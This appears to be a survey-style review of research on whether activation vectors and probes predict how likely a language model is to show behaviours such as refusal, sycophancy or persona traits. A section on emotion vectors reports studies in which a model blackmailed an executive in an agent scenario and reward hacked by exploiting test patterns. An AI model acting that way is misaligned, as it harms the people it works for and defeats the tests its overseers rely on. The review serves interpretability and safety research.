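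A vector does not need resampled rates as labels. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) study probes trained by labelling every step of a response with its final outcome. They prove that, with unlimited data, the best possible probe predicts the average propensity of all the prefixes that share a given activation history. A probe fitted to resampled rates would have the same target. The covariance identity for difference-of-means vectors also relies on the fact that averaging over enough examples turns single outcomes into propensities.

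Where the experimenter records the activations matters more. A vector built from text that already shows the behaviour is mainly a detector, so the contrast has to come from prefixes that do not yet show it. The experimenter can build such a vector from the same sampled responses, with almost no extra compute, by averaging activations from tokens before the behaviour appears.

The recording position also explains why the two studies' results are compatible. Zur and colleagues chose their vector for how well it classified responses, which led them to a token near the end, where a detection feature works best. Their probes, like the more successful ones in the later study, were trained on resampled rates throughout the response.

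### Choosing sentences by predicted behaviour

Kortukov and colleagues also used their predictions to control the models. Their method, Future Probe Controlled Generation, has the model write ten candidates for each next sentence. A probe with a hidden layer predicts the rate of the behaviour from the activation at the end of each candidate. The method then keeps the candidate with the highest or lowest predicted rate, without altering the model's activations.

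For the DeepSeek model, the share of short-sighted choices rose from 46% to 89% or fell to 5%, depending on the direction. Some effects were much smaller. For example, attempts to reduce wealth seeking in gpt-oss-20b lowered it only from 7.7% to 6.3%. Difference-of-means steering was sometimes stronger, but it degraded the text more often.

This experiment provides some additional evidence about the probes because it tests them on ten candidate sentences that follow the same prompt and reasoning. As the last section showed, the average propensity over all possible next sentences equals the current propensity, so choosing among them at random would not change the rate of the behaviour on average. The large shifts therefore show that the probes' scores are related to the propensities after the candidate sentences.

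The relationship does not have to be strong, however. If a response has fifty sentences, an average gain of 0.045 in the log-odds per sentence would raise a rate from 46% to 89%. A vector can therefore be used to control a whole response successfully even if its predictions for each sentence are rather imprecise.

### Weaker results in mathematics

Subhnil and colleagues found much less agreement between probes and resampled rates on difficult mathematics problems. They used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and estimated the probability of reaching the correct answer by sampling 4 to 16 continuations at regular points in each solution. Their main probe was a small transformer trained to predict the final outcome from the activations of each step so far.

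This probe predicted whether the final answer was correct with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one, so the activations added little here beyond those features.

The more important result comes from comparing two groups of solutions that ended in a wrong answer. In the first group, more than 10% of the continuations from the last resampled point still reached the correct answer. In the second, that rate was above 10% early on but had fallen to 10% or less by the last resampled point. A measure of propensity should give the first group higher scores.

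For the larger model, the probe did the opposite. When one solution was drawn from each group, the probe scored the hopeless one higher 76% of the time. This may be because a model that has settled on a wrong answer produces much the same activations as one that has settled on a correct answer. Another probe, trained on resampled rates for the incorrect solutions, scored the hopeless solution higher only 40% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues caution that the two probes also differed in design, so the labels may not fully explain the different results.

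The reversal shows that a score can predict outcomes well overall and still disagree with resampled rates within an important group of prefixes. This group contains only solutions that turned out to be wrong, so the disagreement is not a general failure of calibration. But the score would mislead someone who wants to know whether a second attempt would succeed.

Subhnil and colleagues also report that a probe trained on resampled rates had a larger average error than a constant prediction of zero. The probe may be better than this suggests, because predicting the median minimises average absolute error. If 60% of the true rates were 0 and the rest were 0.5, always predicting 0 would give an average error of 0.20, while always predicting the correct mean of 0.2 would give 0.24. The same probe separated the two groups of wrong solutions at the last resampled point with an ROC area of 0.91,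 so its scores were evidently useful for ranking the rates, even though they estimated their size poorly.

These negative results are tentative because Subhnil and colleagues sometimes recorded a step's activations before the step ended, and they estimated each rate from few continuations. They acknowledge that better data might reveal a signal their probes missed.

### Projections at the end of the prompt

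The closest tests of the plain projection score use activations from before the response begins. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) had five small chat models answer yes-or-no questions after writing out their reasoning. For each task, they sorted 500 responses by the model's own final answer and built a difference-of-means vector from the activations at the last prompt token. They then predicted the model's answers to 500 other questions using the cosine similarity between this vector and the activations for those questions.

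At the best layer, the area under the ROC curve was at least 0.99 for spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 for sports questions, and only 0.69 to 0.88 for logical deduction. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the models depend on writing out their reasoning. Doing so improved accuracy most for logical deduction, which suggests that the models often worked out those answers while they wrote.

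These results show that a difference-of-means vector built at the last prompt token can predict the final answer before the model writes any reasoning. So not every difference-of-means vector fails the way detection features do. But Cox and colleagues compared each score with only one sampled answer, so two questions remain.

An ROC area close to 1 means that the answers were almost determined before the reasoning began, so nearly all the propensities must have been close to 0 or 1. It does not show whether the score would place a propensity of 0.3 below one of 0.5. The lower areas for logical deduction could come from middling propensities or from a poor score, and resampling each question would show which.

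It is also unclear what the vector represents. The models answered most of the questions correctly, so an activation that encodes whether a statement is plausible would also predict whether the model calls it plausible. Cox and colleagues think the vectors probably capture general concepts of this kind.

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne et al., 2025) used projections at the end of the question to predict whether a model's answer would be correct. A direction built from trivia questions also predicted correctness on other sets of factual questions, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the mathematics problems in GSM8K, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster et al., 2026) reports an area under the ROC curve of only about 0.6 to 0.7.

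Lugoloobi and colleagues compared activations from before the response with resampled rates, but they used fitted linear probes rather than difference-of-means vectors. They estimated success rates on mathematics competition questions from 50 responses per question for two Qwen models and 5 for gpt-oss-20b. The rank correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.64 for both Qwen models. For gpt-oss-20b, it was 0.58 with little reasoning and fell to 0.40 with the most reasoning. A baseline that used only the words of the question did worse than the probes for every model, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.47.

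The decline may have occurred because the activation at the end of the prompt contains less information about the results of long reasoning, or because the five responses per question gave noisier labels. More reasoning also leaves more to be decided after the prompt, but this alone would not stop a perfect measure of propensity from ranking the questions correctly, because the success rate is an average over all possible chains of thought and so is fixed for each prompt, however long the reasoning is.

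### Differences between token positions

Activations from later in a response don't always predict behaviour better than earlier ones. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, fitted probes to predict whether two reasoning models would call a software tool. Before the reasoning began, the best probes had areas under the ROC curve above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. The areas dropped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and returned almost to 1 by the end.

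This drop in accuracy must have occurred because the activation at a single token omitted some of what earlier activations contained. Changes in the propensities can't explain it, because a longer prefix contains everything in the shorter one, so the best possible prediction from the whole text never gets worse on average as the response grows. The drop is probably partly due to activations in the middle of a sentence, which largely represent the current word and its immediate context. A projection score recorded there could fall even if the resampled rate stayed constant.

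Esakkiraja and colleagues also computed a difference-of-means vector at the end of the prompt from responses with and without a tool call. They describe it as "a proxy for the model's latent propensity" to call a tool. However, they tested the vector by steering with it, and the ROC areas are for the separate, fitted probes.

Directions from existing contrasts were close to useless for forecasting in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which studies models that recognise a test without mentioning it. The task was to predict, from an activation just before the reasoning, whether a model would later write a particular marker. Four contrastive directions had median ROC areas between 0.45 and 0.56 over four benchmarks, where chance is 0.5. One direction reached 0.93 on one benchmark but fell below chance on another. The best newly trained probe had a median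 of only 0.66, so at least part of the difficulty lay in the task or the activations.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare raw projection scores with resampled rates for the same prefixes. Levy and colleagues describe a related gap in earlier work, where probes of internal states predict properties of the current response, such as whether its answer will be correct, but not how outcomes would be distributed if the model were run many times.

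| Method of reading | Compared with single outcomes | Compared with resampled rates |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means projection | Cox and colleagues; Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues; Zur and colleagues (late tokens) | None |
| Fitted probe | Esakkiraja and colleagues | Zur and colleagues; Kortukov and colleagues; Lugoloobi and colleagues; Subhnil and colleagues |

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) came close to testing whether vector projections agree with resampled refusal rates. They collected up to 25 responses to each of 1,946 prompts, most of them harmful or borderline requests. They built refusal vectors by contrasting prompts that a model consistently refused with prompts that it consistently answered. Removing these vectors from the model's activations increased compliance, but they did not compare projections with the refusal rates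 they had measured.

Some prefixes in their resampling data would make a good test. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model received a request to explain how to commit identity theft. When its chain of thought began with the remark that it was trying to figure out how someone might do this, 15 continuations had an average compliance score of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it began with the remark that someone was asking how to do it, the average was 0.00. Neither opening contains a refusal, so a vector that only detects refusals should give both a low score, while one that measures propensity should separate them clearly.

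The probe results give a rough upper limit on how accurate a plain projection could be. A projection followed by a threshold is a linear probe whose weights come from the difference of means. With enough training data, a probe with freely fitted weights should do at least as well on similar prefixes. A difference-of-means vector is therefore unlikely to beat the accuracies of 64% to 91% that Kortukov and colleagues reported by much at the layers they used. It could do considerably worse, because unequal noise affects a plain projection more than a fitted one, as it did in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments on finished texts.

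## Does the score follow behaviour from one prompt to another?

Most tests of projection scores compare them with behaviour across many different prompts, usually with a judge model rating only one or a few responses to each. Prompts with higher scores tend to produce more of the behaviour, but they also differ in topic, wording and length, any of which can raise both the score and the behaviour. A score can therefore correlate strongly with behaviour across the whole set and still be nearly useless for telling which of two similar prompts is more likely to produce it.

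### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a difference-of-means vector for a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the term in a 2025 paper from Anthropic. *Persona vectors* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the paper, focuses on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

The procedure needs only a trait's name and a short description. From these, a language model writes pairs of opposing system prompts, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI", and 40 neutral questions. The model under study answers each question ten times under each system prompt, according to *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The vector contrasts the responses that show the trait with those that do not.

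Vectors built from finished responses might mainly detect a trait in text that has already been written. To test whether they also predict the trait in a response, the researchers wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging the trait to encouraging it, and combined them with various user questions. They recorded the activation at the last prompt token, before the model had written anything, and projected it onto the vector. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly the response expressed the trait. Higher projections went with higher ratings for all three traits.

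These vectors evidently do more than detect a trait in the model's own text, but they may still be detecting it in the prompt. A system prompt that tells a model to be evil mentions evil, and a model that follows it will give evil answers, so anyone who read the prompt could predict those answers without the vector.

The ratings also measure something slightly different from propensity. An average rating of 50 out of 100 could mean that every response is mildly sycophantic, or that half are extremely sycophantic and the rest not at all. The average reflects how often the behaviour occurs only in the second case.

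### Correlations between and within system prompts

Anthropic's plot has one point for each combination of system prompt and user question, so a correlation over all the points mixes two relationships. One is between the averages for different system prompts. The other is between individual questions under the same system prompt. A standard formula combines them:

$$r = \sqrt{g_s\,g_b}\;r_{\text{between}} + \sqrt{(1-g_s)(1-g_b)}\;r_{\text{within}}.$$

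Here $g_s$ is the share of the variance in scores that lies between system prompts, and $g_b$ is the same share for behaviour.

Suppose system prompts account for 80% of the variance in both the score and the behaviour, and the system-prompt averages of the two correlate at 0.95. The overall correlation is then 0.76 if the correlation within each system prompt is zero, and 0.82 if it is 0.3. We can therefore learn very little from an overall correlation of about 0.8 about the relationship within system prompts, which is often the one that matters. For example, a company that runs a chatbot typically uses one system prompt for all its users and wants to know which conversations are likely to go wrong.

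Comparing system prompts is also difficult because the vector itself may change from one prompt to another. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a trait's vector changes with the persona that a prompt gives the model.

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) shows how prompt structure can directly affect persona scores. It presents an interface that displays these scores to people designing their own chatbots. The study used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and eight traits. For each trait, another model wrote 25 system prompts meant to express it at levels from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared these levels with the scores at the last token of the system prompt.

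The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variance in scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. For sycophancy and encouragement it explained 56% to 57%, and for hallucination only 34%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Karny and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best average fit on the same prompts. More importantly, they compared the scores with what the prompts requested rather than with what the chatbot did, so a vector that only detected the request would pass this test.

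Shorter system prompts produced more extreme scores than longer ones with equivalent content, so two prompts that ask for the same personality can receive different scores. Karny and colleagues suggest that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but the score comes from a single token, so the cause is unclear. The scores were also reliable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences.

In a study by Karny and colleagues, 80 participants predicted their chatbot's traits, and their predictions differed from the persona scores for eleven of fifteen traits. Karny and colleagues conclude that users misjudge how their chatbots will behave, but this assumes the scores are correct. Without ratings of the actual conversations, the error may lie in the scores rather than the predictions.

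### Predicting the effects of fine-tuning

Anthropic's researchers also used persona vectors to predict how fine-tuning, meaning further training on a chosen set of examples, would change a model's character. Each training example has a prompt $x_i$ and a response $y_i$. The researchers had the model write its own response $y_i'$ to the same prompt and compared the two. Averaged over $N$ examples, the projection difference is

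$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\bigl(a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y_i')\bigr)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert},$$

where $a(x,y)$ is the activation for response $y$ to prompt $x$.

Fine-tuning makes a model's responses more like those in the training data. If those responses lie further along the sycophancy vector than the model's own, training should make the model more sycophantic. Across the data sets the researchers tried, a larger gap between the two sets of responses along the vector (the projection difference) predicted stronger expression of the trait after training.

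The test was repeated on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with language models. Models trained on the examples with the largest differences expressed the trait more than models trained on random examples, and models trained on the examples with the smallest differences typically expressed it less. This held even after another language model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait, so the vectors carried information that this filter missed. For instance, requests for romantic roleplay activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vaguely worded questions promoted hallucination.

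The quantity predicted here is the average behaviour of a retrained model, not the propensity of the original model at one prefix. But subtracting the score of the model's own response from that of the training response is a useful way to control for prompts. If a prompt's topic adds 3 to the score of every response, a training response that would have scored 2.0 scores 5.0 and the model's own response goes from 0.5 to 3.5, but the difference is still 1.5. A raw score would have made the prompt look alarming because of its topic.

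### An audit of 53 traits

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied persona vectors to a much wider range of traits. The traits cover a clinician's conduct (17), general style and personality (19), teaching young children (8) and working as an agent (9). They studied Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and used gpt-oss-20b to rate both models' responses from 0 to 100.

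They labelled each trait by its average rating without steering and by the gain in that rating at the strongest steering they tried.

| Label | Rating without steering | Gain from steering | Traits in Qwen3-8B | Traits in gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less | 24 | 29 |
| Steerable | Below 70 | 10 or more | 28 | 18 |
| Intractable | Below 70 | 10 or less | 1 | 5 |

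The column for gpt-oss-20b leaves out evil. The model refused to write evil examples, so the researchers could not build an evil vector in the usual way.

Empathy, trustworthiness and all nine agentic traits, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Steering had its largest effects on traits the models did not normally show, including hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged which of the clinician traits were desirable. The models showed six of the seven desirable traits by default and none of the ten undesirable ones. This suggests that the models' defaults follow professional norms, although only one person judged the traits.

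Zeng and colleagues did not compare projection scores with behaviour, so the audit does not test whether a score measures propensity. It does indicate where such a test would be difficult. If a model shows a trait in nearly every response or in almost none, its propensities are all close to 1 or all close to 0, which leaves little variation for a score to predict.

The refusal to write evil examples is a more serious obstacle, because safety researchers especially want a score for behaviours that a model normally refuses to show, and the standard recipe may have no positive examples of them. Zeng and colleagues got around this by using a version of gpt-oss-20b that someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous. They built an evil vector from its responses and added it to the original model, whose average rating for evil rose as high as 61.6.

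The ratings in that experiment had a standard deviation of 44.4. The largest possible standard deviation for ratings with that average is 48.6, so most responses must have been rated close to 0 or close to 100. The average rating here is so not far from the share of evil responses and is a reasonable substitute for it.

The labels are rough. Zeng and colleagues averaged the gain from steering over five to seven layers, so a trait that gained 40 points at one of five layers and nothing at the other four would average 8 and could count as intractable. gpt-oss-20b also rated its own responses, and any bias in its ratings of a trait could also affect how it expresses that trait.

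### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Emotion vectors can test whether a general internal state predicts specific behaviours. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character experienced that emotion. The researchers averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token of each story onwards, then subtracted the average over all the emotions. The vector for "desperate" therefore contrasts stories about desperation with stories about emotions in general.

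The vectors at first also responded to features unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on neutral text, found the directions that accounted for half of the variance in those activations, and removed those directions from the vectors. This serves a similar purpose to the correction for unequal noise. The main findings held without removing these directions.

The vectors were most active on passages about the corresponding emotion. A stricter test used prompts that were identical except for a number. When a user reported taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" score just before the response rose as the dose became dangerous, and the "calm" score fell. Since only the number differed, prompt structure can't explain the change, and the score must reflect what the model inferred from the dose.

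Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether scores at the end of the prompt predict the emotional tone of the response. They chose eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the response, such as one from a user who seems relaxed about chest pains. Scores at the last token before the response correlated at 0.87 with the average scores over the first 20 tokens of the response, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message.

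The model therefore does not simply carry over the user's emotion. But the correlation is between scores and later scores, not between scores and behaviour that a judge has rated. It may also be high partly because some emotions score high before nearly every response. For example, the "loving" score rose at the start of the response for all eight prompts.

The vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase and do not track a lasting state. They can also represent the emotions of any character in the text. A score at the end of a prompt might therefore predict the opening of a response well but a decision a thousand tokens later poorly.

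### Emotions and preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose one activity from each of many pairs, drawn from a set of 64 that ranged from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people. They read each choice from the logits of the two answer letters and combined the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Separately, they asked the model how it would feel about each activity and recorded the emotion scores on the words describing the activity.

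The correlation between score and Elo rating was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile". Some of the 171 vectors would correlate with the ratings by chance, but with 64 activities those correlations would rarely be stronger than about 0.4. A more likely problem is that the activities fell into eight categories, including helpful, neutral and unsafe ones. A score that only separated pleasant categories from harmful ones would correlate strongly with preference even if it couldn't rank the activities within any category.

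### Blackmail, reward hacking and sycophancy

Sofroniew and colleagues then studied harmful behaviours, both by measuring the model's activations along the emotion vectors and by adding the vectors to those activations. The table separates the two kinds of evidence because they are easy to confuse.

| Behaviour | Reading the vectors | Steering with the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for an activity | Correlations of 0.71 ("blissful") and −0.74 ("hostile") | "Blissful" raised Elo ratings by 212 on average; "hostile" lowered them by 303 |
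| Blackmail | Over six prompts, "desperate" was higher and "calm" lower where blackmail was more common | Adding "desperate" raised the rate from 22% to 72%; subtracting it lowered the rate to 0% |
| Reward hacking | In one transcript, "desperate" rose as attempts failed and fell after the cheat worked | The rate was about 5% with "desperate" strongly subtracted and 70% with it strongly added |
| Sycophancy | "Loving" was high on the sycophantic parts of responses | Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy |

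The blackmail test used a scenario much like the one in *Thought Branches*, in which an AI agent learns of an executive's affair. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, notes that the researchers used an early version of the model because the released one rarely blackmails.

They wrote six variations of the scenario and sampled fifty responses to each. The "desperate" score was higher on the variations that led to more blackmail, including when it was measured at the last token before the response. All fifty responses to a variation share that token, so this compares a projection with the rate of blackmail among responses resampled from the same prefix. This partly fills the gap described in the last section.

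However, with only six prompts, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The "desperate" vector also responds to characters other than the agent. Its score jumped when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet. A variation with more dramatic emails could therefore raise the desperation score and, for a different reason, make blackmail more likely, which would also explain a correlation between them.

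The evidence from reading the score is weaker for reward hacking, which means passing a test by cheating. The model had to write a function that ran impossibly fast. The "desperate" score rose after each failed attempt and was high when the model considered exploiting a pattern in the tests. But repeated failure would probably encourage cheating even without a representation of desperation, so the score and cheating would rise together whether or not desperation contributed. The steering results are better evidence that it does contribute, because the researchers added the vector without changing the task.

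The sycophancy results show that a vector can contribute to a behaviour and still be a poor measure of it. Adding the "loving" vector made the model more sycophantic, and the "loving" score was high where the model flattered or humoured the user. But the score also rose just before the model told the user with chest pains that it needed to be direct. Warmth can precede either flattery or an unwelcome warning, so we can't tell from a high score which will follow.

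### The realization effect

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) give a detailed example of prompt structure producing a misleading correlation. They studied the realization effect, a finding from behavioural economics. People who have lost money in a bet that is still open (a paper loss) tend to take more risks in the hope of winning it back, and fewer once the loss is settled (a realized loss).

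Walsh and Barkett first gave 25 language models descriptions of gains and losses and asked how much they would bet next, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs, and how risky a slot machine they would choose, from 1 to 5. The descriptions affected the models' answers differently from how they affect people's. For example, larger realized losses led the models to bet more, whereas people tend to bet less.

They then built a difference-of-means vector in Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, using its layer 18 activations on 756 matched pairs of prompts. In each pair, the positive example described a closed outcome and the other prompt described an open one.

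The vector worked well as a detector. The closed prompt scored higher than the open one in 91% of the 756 pairs set aside for validation, 81% of the 324 pairs that asked the model to make a bet or an investment, and 93% of 28 new pairs that a different model had written.

The score also appeared to predict behaviour, but the association almost disappeared when Walsh and Barkett controlled for features of the prompts. Across individual prompts, a score one standard deviation higher went with a bet 84 francs larger (p < 0.00001). With controls for the subject, whether the outcome was a gain or a loss, the amount of money, which model had written the prompt, and which member of the pair it was, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.78).

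Suppose, as an invented example, that half the prompts are about casinos and half about investments. On average, the casino prompts score 0.8 standard deviations above the overall mean and lead to bets of 310 francs, while the investment prompts score 0.8 below it and lead to bets of 100 francs. Higher scores then go with larger bets across all the prompts, even if the score has no relation to the bet within each subject.

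In a regression over all the prompts, bets would still rise by 84 francs per standard deviation of the score. (The covariance is 0.8 × 105 = 84, and the variance of the standardised score is 1.) Controlling for the subject would reduce the increase to zero.

The two prompts in each pair share a subject and an amount, so comparing them is a stricter test. If the score measured the inclination to bet, pairs with a larger difference in score should show a larger difference in bets. The correlation between differences in score and differences in behaviour was 0.07 for bets and 0.001 for the choice of slot machine.

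A correlation of 0.07 does not rule out a weak relationship. If all 324 pairs produced usable answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.18. Noise in the model's answers would also lower the correlation. The test would also miss an effect that was the same for every pair. If closing an outcome always raised the bet by 50 francs, the differences in bets would all be equal, leaving no variation to correlate with the score.

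Steering did not reveal an effect either. Adding the vector at four strengths raised the average bet by 7 to 15 francs, but subtracting it also raised the average bet, by 12 francs. The median change was zero in every case. Walsh and Barkett caution that they tried only one model, one layer and one token position.

There was no strong reason to expect this vector to predict betting, because its labels describe the prompts rather than the model's choices, and the models in the first experiment had not shown the human effect. A vector built from large and small bets might do better. But the study shows that a vector can reliably detect its concept and correlate convincingly with a behaviour over hundreds of prompts, even when the correlation comes almost entirely from other features of those prompts.

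The persona-vector forecasts are open to the same doubt, because the system prompts that encouraged a trait differed in many ways from those that discouraged it. Instructions do change a model's behaviour, so the score is probably a useful guide to which system prompt a model received. Researchers would have to report the correlation within each system prompt to find out whether the score can also rank conversations under the same prompt.

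## Does successful steering show that the vector measures propensity?

Adding a difference-of-means vector to a model's activations often makes the behaviour more common, which seems to show that the vector also measures propensity. A correlation between scores and behaviour may come from the prompts' topic or wording. But if the model refuses more often when an experimenter adds the vector and changes nothing else, the prompts can't explain the change. The vector must affect refusal, so the amount of it already present in an activation should show how likely the model is to refuse.

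Successful steering does not show that the vector measures propensity, because some vectors change a behaviour without measuring the model's propensity for it. Steering can also fail with a vector that does measure propensity.

### From adding to reading

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung, association, covers whether certain activations go with refusal. The next, intervention, covers whether changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. The third covers whether a different activation would have changed the outcome for one particular prompt. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported.

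Successful steering shows that adding the vector changes the behaviour. It doesn't test whether scores rise with propensity from one prefix to another, which is a question about association. Joshi and colleagues are usually concerned about researchers inferring control from correlation, whereas using steering to validate a measure of propensity infers correlation from control. They also say that a vector that steers successfully may mix several concepts, be one of many that work, or exploit shortcuts outside the model's normal computation.

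The difference between adding and reading can be large. Suppose the log-odds of the behaviour are $w\cdot a + c$, and let $u$ be the difference-of-means vector scaled to length 1. Adding $u$ raises the score by 1 and the log-odds by $w\cdot u$. Among activations that the model produces by itself, a score that is higher by 1 goes with log-odds that are higher on average by

$$\frac{w\cdot\Sigma u}{u\cdot\Sigma u},$$

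where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of all the activations. The two numbers agree if $w$ and $u$ point the same way. In the earlier example with unequal noise and a base rate of one half, adding one unit raises the log-odds by 3.0, but activations that already score one unit higher have log-odds only 1.1 higher. If the labels do not come from the model's own responses, the second number can even be negative while the first is positive.

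We also can't use steering results to choose between vectors. Braun and colleagues' seven vectors for each behaviour steered about equally well, but some were almost perpendicular to each other, so they can't all be good measures of propensity.

### Routes the model does not normally use

A vector may change the output through a part of the model that ordinary text does not activate. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses an illusion of this kind that Makelov and colleagues described in 2024. It arises in patching, where an experimenter replaces an activation's component along a chosen direction with the same component from another text. The direction may combine a part that varies with the concept but does not affect the output and a part that can affect the output but is normally inactive. Patching uses the variation in the first part to activate the second, which produces an effect that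 the model would not produce by itself.

A difference-of-means vector is partly protected against this, because anything that never varies has the same average in both groups and cancels out in the subtraction. The protection fails if the experimenter computes the vector at one kind of token and adds it at another.

Suppose a refusal vector built from finished responses is (3, 0.5). The first coordinate of an activation tracks whether the text contains a refusal and doesn't affect what comes next. Each unit of the second coordinate adds 2 to the log-odds of refusing, but this coordinate is close to zero at the end of every prompt. Adding the vector there raises the log-odds by 1, and adding four times the vector raises them by 4, which is enough to raise a propensity from 0.10 to 0.86. But the activation's projection onto the vector at the same token mostly reflects the first coordinate,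 so the highest scores go to prompts that quote a refusal, such as the earlier request for a translation.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that an activation steered with a difference-of-means vector almost surely matches no activation that any prompt can produce. But the set of possible prompts is countable, so almost any change to an activation, however tiny, would also give one that no prompt can produce. The result would hold even if the steered activation were extremely close to an ordinary one, so it doesn't show whether the model processes the steered activation in an ordinary way.

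### Preference and utility

Strong steering can also damage the text, and some measures of behaviour hide the damage. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, separate a model's preference for a behaviour from its ability to do the task at all. For each prompt they take one completion that shows the behaviour and a matching one that does not. If the model gives these the probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$, then

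$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1-P_+-P_-}.$$

Preference is the logit difference from the first section, extended to whole completions. Utility is the log-odds that the model writes either of the two completions being compared. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for a short restaurant review. Praise and complaint differ in preference, while a jumble of words or a Python script about restaurant data has low utility.

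The following invented figures show how the two can come apart for a question with two possible answers.

| Steering | $P_+$ | $P_-$ | Anything else | Preference | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.25 | 2.20 |
| Moderate | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 1.73 |
| Strong | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 2.20 | −2.20 |

The model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour, measured by the logit difference, rises at every step. But under strong steering the model gives that answer only 9% of the time, less than half as often as without steering. An experimenter who looked only at the logit difference would count strong steering as the best result.

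In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, Xu and colleagues found that preference changed in a straight line at small steering strengths, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest close to zero and fell whether they added or subtracted the vector. They describe preference by

$$\log\frac{P_+}{P_-} = (\alpha m + \beta)\,D(m) + b,$$

where $m$ is the steering strength. The constant $\beta$ is what the activation contributes before steering, and $\alpha$ measures how far the vector lines up with the direction that determines the model's preference. The factor $D(m)$ lies between 0 and 1, and shrinks as steering takes the activation out of the region that the model learned to handle. While $D$ is close to 1, the formula gives the straight line that Bigelow and colleagues found for moderate steering.

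For difference-of-means vectors, the formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variance in preference. But it has nine constants, because it uses separate decay curves for adding and subtracting the vector. The close fit is therefore only weak evidence that leaving the familiar region causes the decline. The utility measure suits short answers better than free text, since a sensible restaurant review lowers the measured utility if its wording differs from the two being compared.

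Even if the formula is exactly right, a steering experiment estimates $\alpha$, whereas measuring propensity requires $\beta$. A partial overlap between the vector and the preference direction is enough to make $\alpha$ positive. Recovering $\beta$ by projection requires either a much closer match or activations that vary little along the vector for unrelated reasons.

Difference-of-means steering also worked better on some tasks than on others. On a scale from 0 to 4, it raised Gemma's power-seeking score from 1.87 to 2.95. On questions about psychopathic traits, it produced the target answer 53% of the time in Gemma and 55% in Qwen, compared with 50% without steering. Vectors trained directly for steering reached 88% to 99%. The log-odds on these questions changed smoothly with steering strength, but apparently not enough to change many answers.

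The same conflict between strength and quality appears in free text. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered responses from three models with roughly 2 to 3 billion parameters, for 150 target concepts such as using emojis or asking a clarifying question. A judge model decided whether each response lacked the concept, included it while answering the prompt coherently (a success), or failed to answer coherently. As the strength increased, the share of successes rose and then fell because more responses became incoherent. Averaged over all strengths, difference-of-means vectors succeeded in 16% to 22% of cases. The best strength varied a lot between concepts, so the average understates how often steering can succeed at a well-chosen strength.

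### Effects that differ between prompts

Steering can work on average and still have the opposite of the intended effect on many prompts. Tan and colleagues showed this in 2024 with two older chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the slope of the logit difference against strength. In several sets, nearly half of the questions had a negative slope, meaning that adding the vector made the target answer less likely.

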